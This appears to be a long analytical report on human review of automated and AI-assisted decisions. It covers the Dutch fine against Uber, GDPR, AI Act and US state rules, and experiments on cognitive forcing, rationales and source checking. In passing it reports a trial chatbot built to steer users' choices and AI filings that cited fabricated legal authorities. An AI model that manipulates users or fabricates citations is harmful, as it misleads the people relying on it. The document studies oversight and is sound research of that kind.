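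The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the AP because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The AP found that Uber had breached the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. It said Uber had since stopped both violations. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

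Uber disputes part of this account. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close the suspended accounts without human review. Uber also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. It considers the fine disproportionate because, it says, few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers money.

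Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, records no final judicial decision. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (November 2026) mentions no step after the appeal. The court may have to decide whether the human reviews Uber describes existed at the time or came later.

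The fine is large, but it offers little guidance on what a reviewer has to do. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case with the AP, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The case would have been harder if Uber had employed someone to click through the same deactivations. However, Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the AP's view that a review would have to be effective and able to change the outcome, which matches the older guidelines.

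Uber deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud and argued that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the software's signals. A lower court accepted this argument, but Amsterdam's court of appeal rejected it in April 2023, in one of a group of judgments on ride-hailing platforms. It did so partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those employees had, and it found their involvement to be little more than symbolic.

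This judgment is more relevant than the fine to offices that already have reviewers, because a company that says people made its decisions may have to show who they were and what they contributed. But the court was deciding whether the human involvement was real, so it did not need to know how many wrong deactivations the team had prevented or how many honest drivers it had wrongly removed.

A European Commission proposal from November 2025 could weaken Article 22 by changing it from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land, which still described the change as a proposal in August 2026, reports that it would let an organisation automate a decision even when a person could make it.

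### Newer rules in Europe and the United States

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, which few other laws mention by name. A separate article requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

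These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Most of Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, so a caseworker who understands the system, knows about automation bias and has a working override button could still accept every recommendation unread. The Act prescribes a review procedure only for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

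Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. Mills & Reeve explain that British organisations can now rely on their "legitimate interests" to automate a decision, which EU law does not allow. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them contest the result and obtain a human review.

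The ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, sets a somewhat higher standard for reviewers than the Act does. Under the guidance, a reviewer should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. The hiring managers whom the ICO found neglecting low-scoring applicants would struggle to meet that standard for the people they rejected.

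California defines human involvement more precisely. From January 2027, businesses must comply with its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, which apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The reviewer must therefore carry out the analysis, which is a stronger requirement than being able to do so. But the rules don't specify what the analysis must include, so a reviewer could settle for quickly comparing the score with a summary of the file.

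Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, covers health insurers that deny a claim or a request for prior approval on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer's medical director must review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. This covers advice from both software and colleagues, which avoids arguments about whether a program counts as AI. The law applies only to denials, not to treatment that a system wrongly approves. The director may also see the recommendation before forming a view, and the next section examines whether this makes independent judgement difficult.

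### What a reviewer could do and still comply

The texts agree on who should review a decision much more than on how that person should examine it.

| Text | What it asks of the review | Proof that review improves decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Authority, competence, all relevant data, real influence | Not required |
| AP draft | The same, with questions about time, design and support | Suggests counting overrides and planting errors |
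| EDPS paper | Means to intervene, information, freedom to override, suitable intentions | Defines good oversight by its results but has no legal force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, interpret and override | Not required by the article |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement | Not required |
| California rules | Analysis of the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the decision | Not required |
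| Arizona HB 2175 | Individual review and independent medical judgement | Not required |

None of the binding texts requires a reviewer to identify each claim in a recommendation and check it. The duty to consider all relevant data comes closest. In the invented benefits case, it should lead the caseworker to check the payslips and bank statement, but it might not lead anyone to ask whether a deposit was a loan from a sister, because the office may not hold that information and nothing in the recommendation suggests that it matters. A conscientious caseworker might still ask, as might a court that interpreted "relevant" broadly, but the rule does not explicitly require a reviewer to look for the recommendation's assumption about the deposit.

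The AP comes closer to addressing the categories and the alternatives. It notes that developers make choices when they turn policy into code, and suggests that training cover exactly what the system assesses and which groups it may flag more often. It also warns that a yes-or-no screen can remove solutions that an official would once have considered. In the benefits case, such a screen might offer "suspend" and "continue" but no button for writing to the family first. These are prompts for designers in a consultation draft, and an office would not break the law merely by ignoring them.

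Legislators have reasons to keep the legal standard general. A fixed procedure that suits housing benefit may suit cancer screening badly, and staff can fill in a mandatory form as mechanically as they click "approve". Legislators would also need evidence that a particular way of reviewing works, and that evidence is mixed. But they require competence and authority without much evidence that these are sufficient. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment had both and still followed many wrong suggestions.

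A reviewer can also pass a test of influence while making decisions less accurate. Reviewer B from the first section introduced more errors than they corrected. B could still satisfy the guidelines on Article 22 and the California rules if B is qualified, reads the file and has authority to change the decision. An organisation could cite B's changed decisions as evidence that its human involvement was real. Someone would have to check which changes were right to discover that B was adding more errors than they removed, and none of the binding provisions in the table requires that check.

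## Does it help to judge the case before seeing the recommendation?

Arizona's law requires an insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgement, but it lets the director read the software's recommendation first. A recommendation seen first can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. It can also affect which evidence they look for. A caseworker who has just read "undeclared income" may scan the bank statement for deposits that fit and overlook the entry that explains one of them.

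Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think before accepting a recommendation, for example by having them record a decision while the recommendation is still hidden. If the two differ, the reviewer knows there is a difference to explain, which someone who saw the recommendation first may never notice. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this order in 2019 and found that people made better decisions when they saw the algorithm's output after deciding on their own.

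Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the term "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty conclusions. They tested three versions. In the answer-first version, people decided unaided, then saw the recommendation and could revise. In the delayed version, people saw the case but waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, which gave them time to form a guess. In the on-request version, the recommendation stayed hidden until they clicked a button. This avoids the resistance people sometimes feel to unsolicited advice, but a person can click immediately and think no harder than before. Only the answer-first version leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the recommendation. Later sections cover other forcing prompts, about assumptions or alternatives.

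### What a disagreement tells the reviewer

Suppose a caseworker working alone gets 80% of cases right, both where the system is right and where it is wrong. The system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The caseworker's first judgement will differ from 80 of the wrong recommendations and 180 of the right ones. Most of the 260 disagreements are therefore the caseworker's mistakes.

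If the caseworker always sticks to the first judgement, 200 errors remain, twice as many as with no review. Review helps only if a second look helps the caseworker tell the disagreements where the first judgement was right from those where it was wrong. If the caseworker keeps the first judgement in 60 of the 80 disagreements where it was right, and in 30 of the 180 where it was wrong, 70 errors remain. In 20 of those, the caseworker and the system made the same mistake, so nothing prompted a second look.

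That last number would often be higher in practice, because cases that are hard for a system tend to be hard for people too, as in the sepsis experiment described earlier.

Agreement with a recommendation can also make a reviewer overconfident. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. The extra trust is reasonable if the two judgements are independent and fairly accurate, but the agreement is falsely reassuring in the 20 cases above.

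The first judgement may also be biased. *Bias is persistent* reports an experiment in which 308 lay people applied a criminal risk scale to a written case. Irrelevant information biased their assessments, and arranging the case information by its relevance to the prediction did not prevent this. The experiment changed the order of the evidence rather than the timing of a recommendation, but it is a reason to doubt that a better order is enough to prevent bias.

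### The meal-photograph experiment

In the Buçinca experiment, 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

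Each participant completed two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different condition in each block. In one condition, participants had no AI. In others, they saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and estimated how much carbohydrate each replacement would save. One version also gave a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The remaining conditions were the three forcing versions.

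| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

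The study became known for finding that forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only people who had copied both the wrong ingredient and its suggested replacement, the rate fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing conditions also did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy in finding the ingredient was 41 percentage points lower for people who saw the suggestion and explanation from the start than for people without AI, and forcing recovered 19 of those points.

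Forcing did not improve accuracy over all questions. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt a little when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people with immediate suggestions found the right ingredient about 72% of the time and people under forcing about 67%. In the terms of the first section, c rose from 8% to 27% (counting only overrides that ended in the right ingredient) and f rose from about 28% to 33%. The two changes nearly cancelled out because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Both groups scored well below the 75% that the AI achieved alone.

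The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people pause in some way but gives no particular reason to choose the answer-first version over a 30-second delay.

People under forcing rated the system as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. They also liked and trusted it slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. A correlation gives stronger evidence of a trade-off between ratings and performance, since people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. An office that chooses a review screen by asking staff which one they prefer could end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

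Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing mainly benefits people who score high. When the AI was wrong, high scorers' success in finding the ingredient rose from 8% to 29%, but low scorers' rose almost as much, from 9% to 26%. The gap was clearer when success also required the right replacement, with high scorers rising from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to 6%. Of these last two rises, only the high scorers' was statistically significant, but that does not establish that the two groups responded differently. High scorers also liked and trusted the forcing versions less than the immediate suggestions, while low scorers showed no such dislike.

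Later work gives an office little reason to choose reviewers by their need for cognition. In AI-assisted loan decisions, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in this trait.

### Heart sounds and a failing system

In a trial from November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues randomly assigned 48 people to see an AI's recommendation either before or after making a first judgement (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. The AI system got worse as they used it.

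Each person listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but they set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each recording with a picture of a different heart sound, as a further sign that something was broken. The answer-first group classified each sound and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then replay the sound and change either answer. The other group saw the recommendation just before hearing each sound.

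Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The physicians were more accurate than the system in every block after the first, so they were not simply copying it, and their review in those blocks was substantive by the definition in the first section. But they would have done better without the recommendations. The answer-first group's unaided classifications stayed about equally accurate throughout, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the final, assisted ones.

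In the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians made about 19 errors per 100 decisions, compared with the 10 they would have made by accepting every recommendation.

Judging first did not help overall. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there shows how often people caught the error. It was 65% for people who saw the recommendation first and 52%, close to chance, for people who judged first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. But scores varied widely between people, and a simple comparison calculated from the published averages gives a range from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. Averaged over all 40 sounds, the two groups hardly differed. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first gave no benefit than that it did harm.

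Only 12.5% of participants, three people in each group, mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people gave up sound first judgements because they had lost confidence in them. In the answer-first group, confidence in the initial classification had fallen significantly by the third block, although those classifications were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Physicians who kept disagreeing with a system they believed to be 96% accurate may have concluded that their own hearing was at fault.

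This explanation is plausible, but the researchers describe it as exploratory. From the first block to the last, confidence in the final answer and trust fell by nearly the same amount (0.35 and 0.37 points on five-point scales), so the claim that confidence fell "faster" depends on when each fall became detectable. The trial also didn't vary the stated accuracy, so it cannot show what would have happened if participants had heard a lower figure or none.

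The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the decline in assisted accuracy, although the stable unaided results count against this. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. Real failures are also usually less dramatic than a fall to zero over 40 cases. Examining a patient or consulting other tests might have given participants firmer grounds for keeping their first answer, but they could do neither.

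### Why forcing helped in one trial and not in the other

| | Buçinca and colleagues | Schlicker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find an ingredient in a photograph and replace it | Judge a heart sound normal or abnormal |
| People | Online workers | Medical students and physicians |
| Share of recommendations that were wrong | 25% | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% |
| Stated accuracy | A confidence figure on uncertain suggestions, in one comparison group | 96% for everyone |
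| Comparison group | Suggestion with explanation at once | Recommendation just before the recording |
| Right answers on wrong recommendations | 27% with forcing, 8% without | 52% with forcing, 65% without (last block) |

Greater expertise doesn't explain the split, since the online workers benefited and the physicians did not. Experience also made no difference within the heart-sound trial. How easily people could check the recommendation seems a more likely explanation. When the meal AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Someone who had looked at the plate could see that the rice, for example, was missing from the AI's list. A physician who heard a murmur in a recording that the AI classified as normal could only listen again, and might be less sure of the murmur the second time.

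The comparison groups also differed. People who saw the meal suggestions immediately did so badly when the AI was wrong that almost any interruption could have helped. The physicians who saw the recommendation first still had to listen to the recording before answering, and they already overrode most of the wrong recommendations in the last block.

The 96% figure may also have mattered, because it gave people a reason to yield whenever they disagreed with the AI. It was badly out of date by the end, since the AI was right on only half of the 40 sounds. Offices could easily make the same mistake by quoting a vendor's validation result long after the cases have changed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* suggests that what people are told about a system can change how much it influences them. Its participants classified tissue samples with an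 AI that was consistently wrong about one type of sample, then classified more without it. Warnings about AI error reduced how much they repeated the AI's mistake when working without it. But a general warning could also raise the false override rate.

The other recent results are mostly discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 participants made psychiatric violence-risk decisions with AI recommendations. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among participants with low need for cognition. This somewhat supports the view that forcing depends on people's willingness to think hard. However, the experiment measured bias, so it doesn't show how many wrong recommendations participants caught in total.

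An earlier experiment on a similar decision suggests changing how the recommendation is worded instead of adding a step. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental-health crisis. Without the system, neither group showed bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged a feature of the case, they kept their original, unbiased pattern of decisions.

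A 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues did find a benefit from a different form of forcing. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues report, participants saw part of the AI's solution and completed the rest themselves. They relied less on wrong answers than people who got no explanation, but showing the whole solution worked better still, so the study is weak support for withholding information.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trial, with 150 participants, tested whether forcing people to respond in writing to a warning made it more effective. Participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. They followed 71.7% of its steered recommendations with no protection, 53.7% when a warning appeared at the relevant moment, and 63.0% when they also had to write a response to the warning. The last figure did not differ clearly from either of the others.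 The trial found no sign that the written response helped, though with about 30 people in each group it could have missed a modest effect.

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (2023) argues that people decide whether to engage with an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In its five studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem alone. Reviewers who must judge a case first have to spend effort on it, but they can still avoid the further effort of resolving a disagreement by accepting the recommendation. This would help explain the results above, and why some of the 46 physicians in the trial described earlier gave up their own correct answers.

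### Comparing the two assessments criterion by criterion

If the difficulty comes after the first judgement, a review process could make it easier to resolve disagreements between the reviewer and the AI. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that tries to do this for documents such as grant applications, tenders and academic papers. The reviewer must finish an independent evaluation before seeing the AI's results. The tool then shows the two evaluations side by side and highlights where they differ. For each criterion, the AI gives its result with a justification, excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy or guideline. Reviewers can mark a piece of reasoning as wrong and say why, and the tool logs these comments.

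Comparing judgments at this level could reveal errors that comparing only final answers would miss. In the invented benefits case, the caseworker and the system might both conclude that the family's income was over the limit in March. But the caseworker relied on a payslip, while the system included the wages of the son who had moved out. Their entries for household members would differ even though their conclusions match, and the overpayment may be much smaller than the system calculated.

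It could also narrow the second look. A caseworker who knows the only difference concerns the son can check the son's address without rereading the whole file. But more rows mean more disagreements, and many will be trivial or the reviewer's own mistakes. A reviewer may also abandon a correct judgement because an excerpt is well presented.

Zhang and colleagues did not test which of these effects is larger. They demonstrated DOCUEVAL by simulating the review of one research paper against a software-engineering conference's criteria, such as novelty and rigour. This showed that the tool can produce the comparison, but they did not measure whether reviewers made better decisions, caught more errors or changed their minds for good reasons.

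### Time now and skill later

Judging every case first uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. If an unaided judgement takes ten minutes, 1,000 cases take about 167 hours before anyone sees a recommendation. Delaying each recommendation by 30 seconds adds about eight hours. The meal experiment found no detectable difference between the two approaches, but its participants were judging plates of food, which they could look over in 30 seconds. A caseworker needs longer than that to read a benefits file, and could spend the delay checking email instead.

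Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, so the office would need to predict which cases those are. It could use the system's own uncertainty as a guide, but this would miss cases where the system is confident and wrong. A random sample would include some of them. In the example above, asking for a first judgement on one case in ten would take about 17 hours per 1,000 cases. The Dutch authority's draft already mentions having reviewers decide some cases before the system does.

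Staff can also rubber-stamp the first step. A caseworker who expects to follow the system anyway might enter "continue payment" every time and wait for the recommendation. A long run of identical entries would reveal this, but varied guesses would not. Fischer and Schraffenberger note in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple method for assessing whether someone is mentally engaged. They propose developing a questionnaire, but it would depend on disengaged reviewers admitting that they were disengaged.

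Preserving reviewers' skill may be a better reason to judge first than catching immediate errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessments could help physicians keep their diagnostic ability, though a trial of 40 heart sounds could not test this. The Polish colonoscopy figures described earlier are consistent with doctors losing skill after they start using AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered the AI's recommendations instead of simply accepting them.

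Those findings make the benefit plausible, but they don't show how much practice a reviewer needs. One case in ten might be enough for a caseworker who sees similar files every day but far too little for a radiologist who has to recognise a rare tumour.

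## How can a reviewer check the claims in a recommendation?

A reviewer who judges a case first and then sees a different recommendation still has to work out which is wrong. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could only listen again, and many gave up a correct answer. A caseworker with a benefits file is in a better position, because they can check many of the recommendation's claims about the family against other records.

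### The housing-benefit case, statement by statement

Suppose the system in the invented case gives this reason for suspending the payment: the family declared £1,400 for March, but its account received £2,150, which is above the £2,000 limit, and the irregular deposits are consistent with undeclared work. The caseworker can split this into five statements and note what evidence could disprove each one.

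| Statement | Evidence that could show it false | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to the family | The bank's record of the account holder | The case collapses |
| The account received £2,150 in March | The bank's own statement | The total may be under the limit |
| The limit was £2,000 | The official rates for March | The total may be under the limit |
| The family declared £1,400 | The signed declaration | The family may have hidden less, or nothing |
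| The deposits are consistent with undeclared work | None, as worded | Nothing definite |

The caseworker uses the third column to decide which statements to check first. For each statement, the caseworker asks whether the suspension would still follow if it were false. The total is only £150 over the limit, so one misread deposit could reverse the result, and the caseworker should check the total early. The total would still be over the limit if the family had declared £1,500, so checking the declared amount can wait.

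The claim about undeclared work is the most damaging to the family and the hardest to test, because irregular deposits are also "consistent with" gifts and refunds. The caseworker could reword it to say that an employer paid in the £750 that arrived on 12 March, which the payer's name on the bank statement might disprove. A claim that nobody can make testable is a poor reason to stop a family's rent money.

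Splitting also shows how easily a short paragraph can contain a mistake. If a paragraph makes four independent statements, each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 11%.

The caseworker then checks the decisive statements against a source that the system did not write. A total on the system's screen cannot confirm the same total in its rationale, because both may come from one faulty query. The Allegheny hotline workers could avoid that problem by opening the county's own records. A caseworker also has to open a cited source before relying on it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) mention that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for AI-generated filings that cited fabricated authorities.

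Zhang and colleagues designed the excerpts and policy links in DOCUEVAL so that reviewers could check claims without redoing the whole evaluation. Excerpts are harder to classify because their words come from the original document but the system chooses them, and it may leave out an important sentence that comes right after the excerpt.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an answer based on retrieved facts can go wrong. The answer may misstate the facts, the search may have fetched the wrong ones, or the database may be wrong or incomplete. In one example, a user asks why spinach is good for gout, and the system finds gout in its database but never looks up spinach. Even if everything it retrieves about gout is accurate, the user has to notice that a row for spinach is missing.

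No trial seems to have tested these steps as a complete procedure. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which breaking data-analysis tasks into editable subgoals and assumptions made people better at verifying and steering an AI's output. This is encouraging, but data analysis is quite different from the work of a benefits office. Some evidence also supports deciding in advance where to look. According to Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects, whereas descriptions of where a system tends to fail improved error checking in three domains. An office that knows its system often mixes up account holders should check for that first.

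### Why a written rationale is not a check

A language model can write a fluent reason for a wrong recommendation as easily as for a right one. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that the model produces its rationale by the same process of text generation as its recommendation. The rationale may fit the recommendation without reflecting how the model arrived at it. If the model misreads a deposit, its rationale will probably rely on the same misreading. A caseworker therefore can't tell from a coherent explanation whether the recommendation is right.

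The researchers, from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, tested the effect of such rationales in a field experiment. They had 72 experts and 156 community screeners decide which of 48 entries to a 2024 health-equity competition met the standard for the next stage. They randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

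Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report 3,002 screening decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, the conference version of the study. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject.

Accounts differ on how much the rationales increased agreement. Pan's *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* reports that AI recommendations raised it by 19 percentage points and rationales by another 5. But Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a commentary on a 2026 version of the study, puts agreement at 54% without AI and about 75% with it, whether or not the AI gave a rationale, which makes the 5-point figure doubtful. In the early version of the paper, rationales made no significant difference on objective criteria, but on subjective ones screeners followed the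 AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

Whether the extra agreement was right depends on what produced it. In the conference version, both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but rationales increased compliance without further improving decisions. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises the 2026 version as finding that recommendations without rationales improved decisions compared with unaided screening, while recommendations with rationales did not. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that rationales led screeners to reject substantially more entries that an expert panel thought should advance, partly by suppressing what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a person correctly departs from a wrong recommendation.

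When the bare recommendation led screeners to agree, they were right more often than wrong. The rationale led to further agreement, but this brought no improvement and some additional wrong rejections. "Wrong" here means that the screener disagreed with a panel of four experts, since nobody knows how the rejected ventures would have turned out. GPT-4 is also an old model by 2026, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes or produce more persuasive rationales for them. The tendency towards rejection may not carry over to benefits decisions either. Turning down a competition entry leaves things as they are, but a caseworker may hesitate more to suspend a payment because a family could lose its home.

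Mouse-tracking data weakly suggest that checking helps. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective grounds for failing an entry were more likely to override the AI, particularly when they had a rationale. But they may have clicked because they already doubted the AI, and the result doesn't show how many of those overrides were right.

*Innovating with Generative AI* suggests withholding rationales when people screen ideas. That removes the persuasive text, but also the statements a reviewer could check. A benefits office could instead keep the facts and drop the argument, although the paper's experiment did not test this. The caseworker would see the March total beside the bank's statement, without a paragraph interpreting irregular deposits.

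### When checking takes less effort than deciding alone

The verification-cost account comes from the 2023 paper described in the previous section. It found that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make checking easier than solving the task alone. Participants in its five studies (731 in total, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues) solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI.

For example, if an AI draws its route through a maze, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much easier than finding a way through. If the AI describes the route in a long paragraph of left and right turns, checking it may be as tiring as solving the maze.

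The account can be put in simple terms. Let s be the effort of deciding the case alone and v the effort of checking the recommendation with the explanation's help. Let b be the most effort the reviewer thinks a check is worth. Without an explanation, the reviewer checks only if s is no greater than b. An explanation therefore leads to a check that would not otherwise have happened only if

v ≤ b < s.

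Suppose a caseworker is willing to spend five minutes checking a recommendation. Reading the whole file takes ten minutes, but opening a linked bank statement takes two, so the caseworker will check the recommendation if the link is there. Adding a rationale doesn't help if the caseworker can test it only by reading the whole file, which still takes ten minutes. If the caseworker will spend only one minute on each case, even the link won't help, because they won't have time to open it.

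This also suggests how an explanation could make matters worse. The effort a reviewer thinks worthwhile depends partly on how likely an error seems. A persuasive rationale can make an error seem unlikely, which lowers b but not v. Blanchard and colleagues similarly contrast sources, which make an answer easier to verify, with explanations, which may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

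Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation. This fits most of the evidence, although an explanation can also expose a reason that the reviewer rejects on principle. In a loan experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation when the explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought the predictions and avoided the explanations, so making a check easy does not help if the reviewer would rather not see the result.

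### Sources, passages and explanations compared

Experiments with language models mostly support the verification-cost account. Blanchard and colleagues review one by Kim and colleagues, in which people answered factual questions with the help of a language model that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model's responses included sources or noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, and people who saw them asked fewer follow-up questions.

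Reading the sources may not explain why they helped. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants in that experiment opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had chosen reliable sources with correct information, so participants may have relied partly on the sources' names. A caseworker who relies on an official-looking link without opening it has not checked the claim it supports.

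Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support for checking facts that an AI had extracted from articles on wildlife conservation. Their 162 participants, recruited from the public, each judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced some correct answers with plausible false ones, so that on average 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another had only the three paragraphs that a search method ranked as most relevant, and the third had only an explanation written by a language model.

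| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Detection rate (c) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| False override rate (f) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages and the 30% error share. People with the AI explanation caught roughly half as many wrong answers as people with the paragraphs, but they almost never rejected a right answer, so the difference in overall accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

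The order could reverse if fewer answers were wrong. If 10% were wrong and the same rates held, about 11 errors per 100 answers would remain with the full article, 16 with the paragraphs and 8 with the AI explanation, compared with 10 without review. The rates would probably change, since people who see fewer errors tend to reject less. But the calculation shows why an office should not choose a display on its detection rate alone. It might still choose the paragraphs if accepting a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

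When the answer was a short fact, such as a location, the kind of support made no detectable difference to accuracy. When it was a list or summary, people with the full article did better than people with the AI explanation, presumably because the relevant details were spread over several pages. In the benefits case, a short excerpt may be enough to check the March total, but checking a claim about a "pattern" of deposits requires the whole statement.

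The participants had no professional stake in the answers, and people who saw paragraphs or explanations could not open the article. Warren and colleagues removed the second restriction by letting everyone in their experiment open two evidence documents on the same screen. They asked 208 online participants to judge eight fact-checking claims with an AI system whose verdict was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

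Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used a wrong verdict. They used wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. They used correct verdicts 73% of the time. When people declined a verdict, they chose to "do more research", so declining a correct verdict took extra time but did not produce a wrong decision.

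The explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups. Reading less did no measurable harm in this study, perhaps because most people still opened some evidence and could turn to the rest when an explanation looked weak. It could matter more for a caseworker with hundreds of files, who has a stronger reason to stop at the explanation.

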